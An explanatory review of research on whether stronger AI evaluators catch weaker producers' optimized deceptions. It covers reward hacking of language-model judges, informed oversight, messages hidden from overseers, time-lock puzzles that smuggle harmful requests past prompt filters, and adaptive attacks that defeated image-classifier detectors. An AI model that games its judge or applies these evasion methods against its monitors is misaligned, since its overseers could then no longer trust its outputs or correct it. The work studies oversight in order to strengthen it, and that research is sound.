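# Does a more powerful evaluator reliably catch a weaker adversary's optimized deceptions?

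## What the question asks and what "more powerful" can mean

AI developers often use one system to check the output of another. A language model may grade a second model's answers during training, or a filter may screen a chatbot's replies before customers see them. No checker is right every time, so these arrangements rely on the assumption that a checker more capable than the system it checks will notice bad work that only looks good. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption on image classifiers, Go programs and language models, and whether it holds depends a good deal on what "more capable" means.

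A small experiment from October 2026 includes most elements of the question. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a language model on school arithmetic problems and had a larger model from the same family score its answers. The small model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size), and the larger one had 7 billion. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, Quincy draws 20 more than Peter, and the question is how many they drew altogether. The small model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 makes 31 instead of 41. The larger model still gave the solution a score of 0.82 out of 1, high enough to count as accepted.

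One such mistake proves little. Wang chose the example by hand as a typical one, and the larger model already accepted about 22% of the small model's wrong answers before this training began. The concern is that this share had risen to around half by late in the training.

### Producers, evaluators and optimizers

The *producer* is the system whose output is being checked, here the small model. An *evaluator* is any system that decides whether an output is acceptable. A *judge* is an evaluator, usually a language model, that scores a producer's outputs, often to supply the reward for training the producer. Papers on mathematics and coding tend to call a judge a verifier. A *detector* is an evaluator that flags inputs or outputs as malicious or manipulated.

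In reinforcement learning against a judge, the producer (called the *policy* in this setting) writes several answers to each problem, and the judge scores them. The training algorithm adjusts the producer's parameters to make answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. After many rounds, the producer mostly writes the kind of answer that the judge scores highly, whether or not it is right.

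An *optimized deception* is a bad output that search, training or repeated attempts have turned up because the evaluator accepts it. The definition deliberately leaves out intention, because such outputs can arise without any aim to deceive. If one answer in a group of eight is a confident solution with a mistake in its last line, and the judge scores it above the other seven, the algorithm makes answers like it more common. In Wang's setup the algorithm receives only the judge's score, so it treats a correct solution and an error that the judge missed in the same way.

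*Reward hacking* means raising the judge's score without doing the task better. Some papers use a stricter definition. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), for example, defines it as a rise in the trained reward while the true objective falls. The small model's accuracy on fresh problems stayed at about 61% under the 7-billion-parameter judge, so this case meets only the first definition.

The optimizer can be a person or another model. A researcher who alters an image until a classifier misreads it is optimizing, and so is a language model that rewords a refused request until a filter lets it through. All such optimizers are usually called adversaries, although the word suggests more cunning than they need. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that in practice the adversary might be as unsophisticated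 as stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, which nudges parameters in whatever direction improves the score. In one such case, reported in *Gaia2* (2026), a paper presenting a benchmark for AI agents, an agent in training came to pad its outputs with needless complexity, which overwhelmed the language-model judge and got the outputs accepted. The developers added a check on style, and the problem went away.

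### Senses of "more powerful"

Wang's judge was nearly five times the size of the producer. But it was not necessarily stronger in every way that matters, because "more powerful" can refer to at least seven different advantages.

Most people take "more powerful" to mean greater *general ability*, which is how well a system does across many tasks, as measured by benchmark scores or, in games, by ratings. *Size* is a rough stand-in for it. The *capability gap* is the difference between evaluator and adversary on one of these measures (in studies of attacks, between target and attacker). When an oversight plan relies on a stronger judge, its designers deliberately make the gap favor the evaluator. The measures do not always agree, and they match resistance to deception even less closely. Wang found that among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families, training fooled some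 far more deeply than others.

*Computation per decision* is the effort that goes into a single verdict. A large evaluator can still be a hasty one. The judge in the picture-counting case had to answer yes or no in one token (a word or piece of a word) with no written reasoning first, while the producer had up to 256 tokens in which to lay out its solution. Adding 5, 8 and 28 was presumably within the judge's ability, but nothing in the setup made it do the sum. Here the evaluator's owner can buy an improvement. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, sampled their judge eight times on every answer and averaged the votes. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the general name for training against an AI judge.)

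The producer usually has more *information about how the output came about*. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the producer reasons in a private section, and the judge reads only the finished answer. Developers can offset this by giving the judge a reference answer, where one exists. Wang's judge had none. A reference answer is a very large advantage, but some judges that were given one in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) still accepted responses with no mathematics in them.

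*Access to the other side's internals* can favor either party. A developer can let an evaluator inspect the producer's parameters, and an attacker who obtains the evaluator's parameters can calculate which change to an output will raise its score. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit queries and read the results. *Gray-box* attacks fall in between, as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. A producer in reinforcement learning is in a fairly favorable black-box position, because the training algorithm can receive detailed feedback. In the arithmetic case, it got a graded score for each answer, which carries more information than a yes or a no.

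*The number of attempts* nearly always favors the producer, which can fail thousands of times with almost no penalty against an evaluator that has to be right about each output. Wang's training algorithm drew 64 scored answers per step, so the producer had written roughly 3,600 by step 57, when the wrong sum appeared. Lyu, Zhao and Qin let each run go to 76,800 answers in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026).

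Attempts help the producer only if some of them hit a weakness in the judge, and Lyu and colleagues calculate how often that happens. If a training step collects *N* answers, a given type of worthless answer makes up a share *p* of them, and the judge accepts that type with probability *f*, then about *N* × *p* × *f* worthless answers earn a reward at each step. They call this product the *exposure* of the flaw. With their *N* of 256, a type that makes up 1% of answers and gets past the judge three times in four has an exposure of about 1.9. In the main experiment, no flaw below that level took hold within 300 steps. The experiment was somewhat artificial, since the producer almost never wrote such answers unprompted (19 times in about 175,000) and the researchers had to plant them by fine-tuning. Still, its results suggest that a judge doesn't have to be large to be safe. The smallest judge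 in the study had half a billion parameters against the producer's 1.5 billion, yet it accepted each planted flaw on at most 0.4% of problems, and no run exploited it.

The remaining factor is *who moves last*. In reinforcement learning, the judge is normally frozen while the producer adapts to it for as long as training continues. A published defense or a filter in a product is likewise fixed before adversaries adapt to it. Owners can respond by repairing the evaluator, as the *Gaia2* developers did, but whoever is optimizing against it can then adapt to the repair. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that a producer in training may find new weaknesses faster than people can correct them.

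By this count Wang's judge led in size and probably in general ability. The producer's side had the attempts and the last move.

### Accuracy on average and accuracy under attack

An evaluator's accuracy is usually reported as its average share of correct verdicts on a fixed collection of outputs, which nobody chose with that evaluator in mind. But *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains that a policy trained on a verifier's score drifts toward the inputs that the verifier scores wrongly, because the score is highest there. Under such optimization, *worst-case* performance is what matters, meaning performance on the outputs that are hardest for that particular evaluator.

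A model can be much less accurate on inputs altered to fool it than on ordinary ones. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked an image classifier that was protected by a recently published defense and was right about 95% of the time on ordinary pictures. They reduced its accuracy to 9% by changing each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range.

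The inventors of that defense had reported 46% under the same limit, but they had excluded attacks on the complete system as impractical. A *static test* runs an evaluator against a fixed set of existing attacks or answers. An *adaptive attack* is designed after the defense is complete and uses knowledge of it. Athalye and colleagues restrict it only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker may know and do. They also note that one successful attack shows that a defense can fail, whereas its defender has to show that no attack can succeed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses it examined, even though the inventors of almost all of them had run their own adaptive attacks. *Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks found against it so that it resists them. It was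 among the few defenses whose published claims Athalye and colleagues could not overturn, although it left the classifier right on only 47% of attacked pictures.

Static accuracy is a poor guide to language-model judges too. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to grade mathematics. It clearly outperformed the original model on a fixed test set, but when it supplied the reward, the policy learned to exploit it, which had not happened with the original. Lyu and colleagues later compared the same two judges in their own setup. On hard problems, the policy exploited the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and the one with 93.3% accuracy in one of three. Six runs with planted flaws is a small sample, but the results agree with the earlier finding.

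### Two kinds of error

An evaluator can go wrong by accepting what it should reject or by rejecting what it should accept.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is good** | correct verdict | false alarm |
| **Output is bad** | false acceptance | correct verdict |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator accepts. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Papers on judges call a false acceptance a false positive, because a "positive" there is an answer marked correct. Papers on detectors often call it a false negative, because a "positive" there is an attack.

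Owners can reduce one type of error by moving the acceptance threshold, but this increases the other. To measure the judges, Wang set each threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training, a false alarm rate of 20%. At that threshold, the larger judge initially accepted 22% of wrong answers, which is its false acceptance rate. A stricter threshold would have lowered that rate but caused more false alarms.

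A producer under optimization can exploit an evaluator's false acceptances. Huang and colleagues tested programs that compare an answer with the reference by fixed rules. When such a program accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time, but on average the programs rejected 14% of correct answers. These false rejections made training less effective, increasingly so as the producer improved, but gave it little to exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes training a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven deliberately degraded checkers while an exact checker measured the true score. Training exploited the checkers that erred toward acceptance. Errors that didn't change the ranking of outputs were harmless, and the language-model judge in that experiment belonged to this harmless group.

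### The assumption under test

The assumption is that an overseer kept somewhat stronger than the system it oversees will continue to reject bad outputs, even while something searches for the ones it would accept. There is a reasonable case for this. Kenton and colleagues, who think developers may well use a previous-generation model to judge the next one, write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is the weaker party, and in their experiments a weaker judge did succumb faster. This doesn't establish that a stronger judge would solve the problem, because "stronger" here refers to general ability, which is only one of the relevant advantages, though the easiest for designers to arrange. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says that AI safety researchers have often expected systems to become robust on their own as they become more capable, and disputes that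 expectation. Arbital's *Informed oversight* raises an older doubt about incentives, arguing that an agent that maximizes a reward controlled by someone else can be difficult to oversee even for an overseer smarter than it is.

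## What theory says about strong evaluators and weak producers

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

An accurate judge can still accept a bad output if the producer tries often enough. Suppose a judge accepts 1% of bad outputs, and each error is independent of the others. The chance that it rejects 100 bad outputs in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that it accepts at least one is about 63%. For a judge that accepts only 0.1% of bad outputs, the chance of accepting at least one is just under 10% after 100 tries, but it rises to about 63% after 1,000.

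A judge with false acceptance rate *f* accepts at least one of *n* bad outputs with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, which reaches 63% when *n* is around 1/*f*. So if the false acceptance rate is ten times lower, the producer needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. That may be too many for a person who has to type each attempt, but it probably isn't for a training algorithm. A training run in the study by Lyu and colleagues is 76,800 answers long. If all of them were bad, a judge would need a false acceptance rate below about one in 7.6 million to have less than a 1% chance of accepting any.

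A single slip is enough for someone who wants one forbidden reply from a chatbot, but Lyu and colleagues found that rare slips in training had no lasting effect.

The assumption that errors are independent is usually wrong, and it can make the producer's chances look better or worse than they are. Suppose a judge grades answers to 100 exam problems and accepts 1% of wrong answers overall. If it has a 1% chance of accepting a wrong answer on every problem, a producer with 100 tries at each will get a wrong answer accepted on about 63 of them. With the same average accuracy, the judge might instead accept anything on one problem and make no mistakes on the other 99. The producer then succeeds on that one problem at the first try and gains nothing from further tries. Clustered errors can also help the producer, because training works better than the blind guessing that the formula describes.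 A producer that learns from the verdicts can follow one accepted bad answer with more of the same kind.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write many solutions to short programming tasks and used each task's ordinary unit tests (small checks that run the program on known inputs) as the evaluator. They then ran much more thorough tests to find out which of the accepted programs were correct. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent of the last. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the later attempts all went to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the researchers assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy for each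 of four models was to stop after at most five attempts, even if attempts were free. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

They also found that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often than stronger models' under the same tests, even though nothing in the setup was optimizing against those tests. Simple algebra shows why one might expect this. Suppose that a producer is right with probability *p* on each try, and that the evaluator accepts every correct output and a fraction *f* of wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is then *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *f* at 1%, if the producer is right half the time, 99% of its accepted outputs are correct. If it is right only 1% of the time, about half of its accepted outputs are wrong. The correct share does not depend on the number of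 tries, so a larger budget cannot raise it. A weak producer can therefore be harder to oversee than intuition suggests, because it offers the evaluator more bad outputs for every good one, and the evaluator's few errors then make up more of what it accepts.

All this assumes that the evaluator makes errors the producer can find. If there are none, more tries don't help the producer. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, a program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof against fixed rules. It accepts only correct proofs, so the producer can't fool it by submitting more wrong ones. A proof checker is also far less capable than most of the systems whose proofs it checks.

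### Informed oversight

A weak producer can get past a strong judge by trying repeatedly, but it may need only one try if it has noticed something the judge has not. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about this difficulty as the *informed oversight problem*, and an Arbital entry from March 2016 sets it out formally. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. B cares about a quantity U that measures how good an output really is. A produces an output *y*, B gives it a reward B(*y*), and A tries only to maximize that reward.

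There is a good argument that this should work. Suppose B always sets the reward at its best estimate of U(*y*), and its estimates take account of everything A knows. Then A can't find an output that it expects B to overrate, because B will already have lowered its estimate for any reason A has to think the output overrated. The entry calls such an estimate *efficient* relative to A, much as a share price is efficient relative to a trader who can't predict which way it will move. A can then expect the most reward from the output it expects to be best, so it has an incentive to do good work.

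The argument works only if B knows everything relevant that A knows, and being smarter does not guarantee that. While producing an output, A may think of things that never occur to B. Plagiarism is a familiar example. Suppose an overseer rewards an agent for original stories and is slightly smarter and better read than the agent. The agent copies a forgotten story and changes the names. The agent knows where the story came from, but the overseer would have to search everything ever published to find the source, and being slightly smarter helps little with that. The overseer may therefore give the story full marks even if it could write a better one.

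One of the entry's examples lets us calculate how much stronger the overseer would have to be. It uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. We can model the function as an oracle O, a black box that either side can query but not inspect. Suppose B values strings of the form O(111*x*), where *x* is a 40-bit string.

1. A picks an *x*, puts 111 in front of it, queries the oracle once and hands over the result *y*.
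2. B sees only *y*. The outputs of a good one-way function look random, so nothing in *y* points to *x*.
3. B can only try candidates one at a time, and there are 2^40 of them, about 1.1 trillion.
4. If B can afford a billion queries, a billion times as many as A made, it finds *x* less than once in a thousand attempts.
5. B therefore can't tell A's string from a random one and has to give both about the same reward. A gains nothing by doing what B wanted.

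In this example, the evaluator would have to be around a trillion times stronger than the producer, and each extra digit in *x* doubles that factor.

A less artificial version uses Sudoku. B values a partly filled grid if it can be extended to a full solution. A solves the puzzle and submits part of its solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but if it has many solutions (unlike a newspaper puzzle), B's solution will probably differ from A's, and B won't be able to use it to tell whether A's grid can be completed.

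A comment below the Arbital entry points out a remedy for both cases. B can make the reward conditional on a proof that the output is good. A would hand over the full grid or the string *x*, and B can check either almost instantly. In other cases no short proof of goodness exists, and A can prove only that an output is bad. Suppose B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. A can prove that a picture contains a message by showing how to read it, but has no comparable way to prove that a picture is clean. B therefore has to score all the pictures alike and may reward ones that carry messages. The same problem arises if B wants strings that are *not* of the form O(111*x*). A could draw a string at random, as B would like, or secretly compute one from an *x*. Only A could then reveal the *x*, and it would lose reward by doing so.

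Real tasks tend to mix the two. A programmer can show that a program produces the right results on a list of inputs, but showing that it has no back door is much harder. The comment therefore discusses how an overseer can draw out the arguments against an output. One idea is to reward the producer for information, but a producer that also chooses the output will favor outputs about which there is a lot to reveal. The entry itself suggests letting B see A's reasoning as well as its output. B could then use all of A's information in its estimate, but only if B understands something about how A thinks. Another response is debate, in which a second model argues against the first.

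These examples are extreme because cryptographers design one-way functions to be hard to reverse. They prove that superior intelligence does not guarantee good oversight, but they can't show how many ordinary tasks resemble them. They also assume an agent that knows about a flaw and acts on that knowledge, whereas reinforcement learning can produce a similar result without it.

### Detecting and classifying

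*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that detecting adversarial examples is not much easier than labeling them correctly, even though a detector only needs to notice that something is wrong. The proof compares a classifier, which has to label every picture, with a detector, which may label a picture or reject it. A classifier is *robust* on a picture at distance ε if it correctly labels the picture and every altered version within that distance. A robust detector also has to label the original correctly, but it may reject an altered version instead of labeling it correctly.

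Tramèr shows how to turn any detector robust at distance ε into a classifier robust at ε/2. The classifier first runs the detector on a picture that someone may have altered, and uses the detector's label if it returns one. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has altered the picture by at most ε/2. The original is then within range of the search, and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds a picture that the detector accepts. It may find a different picture first, but that picture is within ε/2 of the altered one, which is within ε/2 of the original, so it is at most ε from the original. A detector that is robust at ε gives every picture in that range either the correct label or a rejection. Since it did not reject this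 one, the label is correct.

Error-correcting codes work on a similar principle. If a sender transmits each digit three times, the receiver can detect up to two wrong copies but can correct only one, by taking the majority. A code that can detect a given number of errors can correct about half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two and the computing time.

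The computing time is a large exception, because the search is far too slow to run on a real neural network. The result is still useful because the search needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of data than by a shortage of computation. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, adversarial training already gives perfect accuracy on altered versions of the training pictures, but not on altered versions of new ones. If he is right, a slow classifier with record-breaking robustness would be almost as surprising as a fast one.

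This gave Tramèr a way to check published claims without attacking the detectors. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. One of them, by Miller and colleagues, supposedly achieved 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against alterations of up to 2.9 on a standard measure of distance. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against alterations of up to 1.45, but the best classifier at the time had only 30%. Another detector's inventors claimed robustness on handwritten digits to alterations larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. None of the researchers mentioned that their results implied a breakthrough in classification. The other two detectors, by Roth and colleagues and Jha and colleagues, had results modest enough to be consistent with the classifiers of the time.

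The 12 claims could still be true, but then the detectors' inventors would have made a major discovery without noticing. Tramèr thinks it much more likely that their tests were too weak, since most of them had tested only against a fixed set of attacks, and other researchers had already broken several of the detectors. (Carlini and Wagner had evaded ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).) Results for *certified* defenses, whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed, also give some evidence that the comparison is fair. The best classifier achieved 39% accuracy at one distance and the best detector 37% at twice that distance, which is close to what one would expect from the proof.

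The result does not carry over directly to judges of text, because it requires a measure of distance between inputs and covers only small changes to a natural input, whereas a language model can write anything. But it does undermine one reason for confidence in evaluators, that they need to understand less because they only have to raise an alarm.

### Filters that are faster than the model

A prompt filter reads what a user types and decides whether to pass it on to a language model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, July 2025) proves that some models cannot be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model itself.

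The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the best-known kind, the solution is the remainder left when a number is squared many times and the result is divided by *n*, the product of two secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help. The puzzle's maker can use the primes to take a shortcut.

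A toy version has primes 5 and 7, so *n* is 35. Squaring 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 35 each time, gives 4, 16, 11, 16, 11 and so on, ending at 16. This is the remainder of 2^1,024, since ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10. Someone who knows the primes can replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24, which is 16, and compute 2^16 directly. Dividing that by 35 also leaves a remainder of 16. With large primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut still takes only a moment, while the puzzle's maker can set how long the repeated squaring takes by choosing the number of squarings.

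In the proof, an adversary locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as the random word choices in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. The filter can't distinguish the prompt from ordinary ones, so it can't block the harmful prompts without also blocking harmless ones. "Much faster" means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than some fixed fractional power of *t*, the number of steps the model can do. The theorem does not cover a filter that takes, say, half as long as the model.

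The theorem is also narrower than some accounts of it. Its proof takes an arbitrary model and constructs a near-twin that behaves the same way on almost all ordinary prompts but also looks for puzzles and solves them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) extends the conclusion to any filter-based system and any future technology. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the near-twin is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before, as when a thief used an obscure flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal more than $60 million in 2016. Someone who can only query a model also has little chance of finding out whether it is the original or the near-twin.

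The main limitation of the prompt-filter theorem here, however, is that it assumes an evaluator weaker than the producer, so it leaves open what happens when the evaluator has more computation. Ball and colleagues make this assumption because an owner with a filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead of the model.

### Evaluators with more computation than the adversary

The same paper contains other theorems that apply to stronger evaluators, but they require stronger assumptions. If the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key, then no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can recognize the harmful prompts, even if it runs for longer than the model. This assumes, in effect, that the model is already working against its owner.

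Another theorem is about filters that read the model's outputs. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no practical filter can tell them from the first model's. Again, this holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model. The harmful content is hidden in a puzzle inside the output, much like the message in the cat pictures, but neither the model nor the filter can solve the puzzle. An all-powerful "oracle" decides what counts as harmful. It stands for the outside world, and nobody can consult it. Ball and colleagues use the theorem to criticize a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that one non-agentic AI system should suggest experiments and a more powerful one should check whether they are safe. The theorem shows that greater power alone can't guarantee the check, but it doesn't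 establish whether real dangers resemble such a puzzle.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner example of a weak adversary beating stronger evaluators. In the basic task, a line through the center of a circle divides it in two. A defender uses labeled examples to learn roughly where the line is, then has to say which side a given point is on. Half of the questions are encrypted under a scheme that lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so the defender can answer an encrypted question but can't see which point it is about.

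Suppose the attacker has the resources to study about 100 examples and the defender about 10,000. The attacker learns only roughly where the line is, but well enough to ask encrypted questions about points close to it. The defender knows the line's position much better, but an unusual share of the questions now falls where it still makes errors. Because the questions are encrypted, it can't see that they cluster around the line. With the constants in the proof, a defender that errs on 0.1% of ordinary questions errs on about 5% of the attacker's, a fiftyfold increase.

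The encryption is essential. The same paper shows that a defender can withstand attackers with unlimited computation if the possible rules in a task are simple enough, meaning that they have a limited *VC dimension*. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules could label in every possible combination. For lines through the center of a circle, it is 2.) The paper also proves that any task in which one attack fools every defender must contain a basic ingredient of cryptography, and so can't be computationally simple. These results may be somewhat reassuring for narrow tasks, but they are less so for open-ended text, which can carry encrypted messages like any other medium.

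In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that every learnable classification task falls into at least one of two groups. In the first, some defender with a computing budget of around *S* holds out against every attacker with a budget well below √*S*. In the second, some attacker with a budget of around *S* fools every defender with a budget well below √*S*. If *S* is a million, √*S* is a thousand. For tasks in the first group, a defender with roughly the square of the attacker's budget can therefore hold out. But the theorem does not show which tasks belong to that group, and a judge five times the size of the producer falls far short of a squared budget.

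The timing of a defender's computation can matter more than the total amount. The same paper describes a task in which every correct answer must advance a long calculation that has no shortcuts. An attacker feeds a trained model's answers back to it as new questions until one lies further along the calculation than the model's training could have reached. The model then fails, and encryption prevents it from recognizing that the question is unusual. Every fixed model is vulnerable to this attack, even from attackers with far less computation than its training used. A defender that waits for the question and then does the next stretch of the calculation withstands attackers with computation comparable to that used in its entire training, and the extra work takes only about the square root of that amount.

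This proves that extra computation per decision can help in a way that a better-trained fixed model cannot. The proof applies to an invented task, and the practical evidence is mixed. Gluch and colleagues cite experiments in which more reasoning usually made language models harder to attack. They also cite a 2022 study of image classifiers by Croce and colleagues, in which defenses that did extra computation on each input were no better than fixed ones once the attacks were adapted to them.

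### Weak verifiers that ask random questions

Theory also offers more encouraging results, beginning with the study of *interactive proofs* in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover that may have unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a verifier with very little computing power tests the claim by asking random questions.

The standard example uses networks of points joined by lines. Two networks count as the same if relabeling the points of one turns it into the other, which can be hard to determine for large networks. A prover claims that two particular networks are different. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. If the networks are different, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin flip,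 so even an infinitely powerful prover is right only half the time. A false claim has about a one in a million chance of surviving 20 rounds, and about a one in a trillion chance of surviving 40.

The verifier needs only a coin, the ability to shuffle labels, and a prover that can't see how the coin lands, so it never has to compare the networks itself.

Ten more rounds reduce the false acceptance rate by a factor of about a thousand, enough to offset a thousandfold increase in the prover's attempts. This works because the verifier chooses fresh questions after the prover has committed to a claim, an advantage that a frozen judge in reinforcement learning lacks. The example also shows that interaction can help where a short written proof is hard to find. "These networks are different" is a negative claim, like "this picture contains no hidden message", and there is no obvious certificate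 the prover could supply.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs let a fast verifier check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. For example, an evaluator far too weak to play the board game Hex well on a very large board could in principle verify a perfect player's claim about who wins from a given position.

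However, all these claims have exact mathematical definitions, and the verifier's questions depend on that structure. Nobody has a comparable set of questions for checking whether a business plan is honest or a long piece of software is safe. For these tasks, an evaluator usually has to rely on its own judgment, and the cases of hidden information apply.

Theory therefore shows that an evaluator's greater strength doesn't guarantee that it will catch every deception. Greater strength also isn't necessary when the task allows a proof or the right kind of questioning. Theory can't determine how often a real adversary can exploit a real evaluator's errors, so finding that out requires attacking actual systems.

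## Ten years of broken detectors for image classifiers

Image classifiers have the longest record of attacks on working evaluators. In 2013, two research groups demonstrated adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to make a neural network mislabel them. Defenders first tried to build classifiers that would still label these pictures correctly. By 2017, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, none of these attempts had worked. Many researchers had turned to detecting altered pictures and refusing to label them, which looked easier.

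### Why detection looked easier

A detector only needs some trace of tampering, and it was reasonable to expect one, since the alterations came from an algorithm and not from a camera. (Tramèr's proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification was still five years away.)

The first seven papers on the idea proposed ten detectors between them. Three used a second neural network trained to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones. Another three used principal component analysis, which describes each picture as a mixture of standard patterns, ordered from those that vary most across a collection to those that hardly vary. Two applied other statistical tests. Of the remaining two, one blurred the picture and the other switched off random parts of the classifier, and both checked whether the label changed.

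Early results were very good. A detector that read the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks.

### The detector as one more constraint

To fool a classifier, an attacker needs to know which way to change each pixel. An attacker who has the network's parameters can calculate this as a *gradient*, a list of how much each pixel pushes the score for a given label up or down. The attacker moves every pixel slightly in the helpful direction, recalculates and repeats. For an original picture *x*, the attack that Carlini and Wagner used searches for the altered picture *x′* that minimizes

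‖*x′* − *x*‖² + *c* · *L*(*x′*)

The first term is the size of the alteration. *L* is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier comes to favor the attacker's chosen wrong label, and the constant *c* balances the two terms.

A detector also computes a score from the pixels, so it usually has a gradient too. The attacker can simply add its verdict to the quantity that the search minimizes:

‖*x′* − *x*‖² + *c* · (*L*<sub>classifier</sub>(*x′*) + *L*<sub>detector</sub>(*x′*))

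The new term shrinks as the detector's alarm score falls, so the search is now for a picture that gets past both networks at once. A small color photograph in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, which presumably leaves plenty of room to meet this extra constraint without any visible change.

Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A *zero-knowledge* attacker does not know that the detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A *perfect-knowledge* attacker has all the detector's parameters. A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a similar detector on other data, attack that, and hope that the same inputs also fool the original.

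The table gives the results for the first two attackers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. "More change" compares the average size of the alteration with what the same attack needed against a classifier with no detector.

| What the detector used | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Second network reading the picture (two detectors) | Caught about 98% on digits; on photographs, 70% with 40% false alarms | Succeeded every time, with about 10% more change on digits and under 5% more on photographs |
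| Second network reading the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on photographs, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded with 34% more change on photographs |
| Principal components of the picture (two methods) | One detected attacks on digits but not on photographs | Succeeded against both |
| Principal components of the inner layers | First stage caught 62% on digits with 37% false alarms, and 56% on photographs with 40% | Not needed |
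| Statistical comparison of whole sets of pictures | Found no difference, even with 10,000 photographs | Not needed |
| How typical the inner-layer values were | Worked on digits but not on photographs | Succeeded on digits with 86% more change, which people could begin to notice |
| Random parts of the classifier switched off | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | Succeeded 98% of the time, with 80% more change on digits and about five times the change on photographs |
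| Blurring | Undid 80% of the weaker attacks | Succeeded with no more change |

The detectors that were second networks did worst against an informed attacker. Carlini and Wagner were not surprised, because a method that can fool one network can probably fool two. Keeping the parameters secret hardly helped. A limited-knowledge attacker trained a copy of one detector on different data and succeeded 98% of the time. The alterations were only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed when there was no detector.

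Some detectors relied on accidental features of the data. The digits sit in the middle of a black frame, so the border pixels of an ordinary digit are nearly always zero, and standard attacks changed them slightly. One of the detectors based on principal components was in effect checking the border. An attacker could leave those pixels alone, and photographs have no such border. On photographs, the detector that checked for atypical inner-layer values scored the altered version as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

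The randomized detector was the hardest to defeat. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. They realized that their attack's objective was badly suited to this detector, replaced that objective, and succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good defense. Even after the second attack, they called this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, although the altered pictures still looked unchanged to a person.

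### Defenses that hid the gradient

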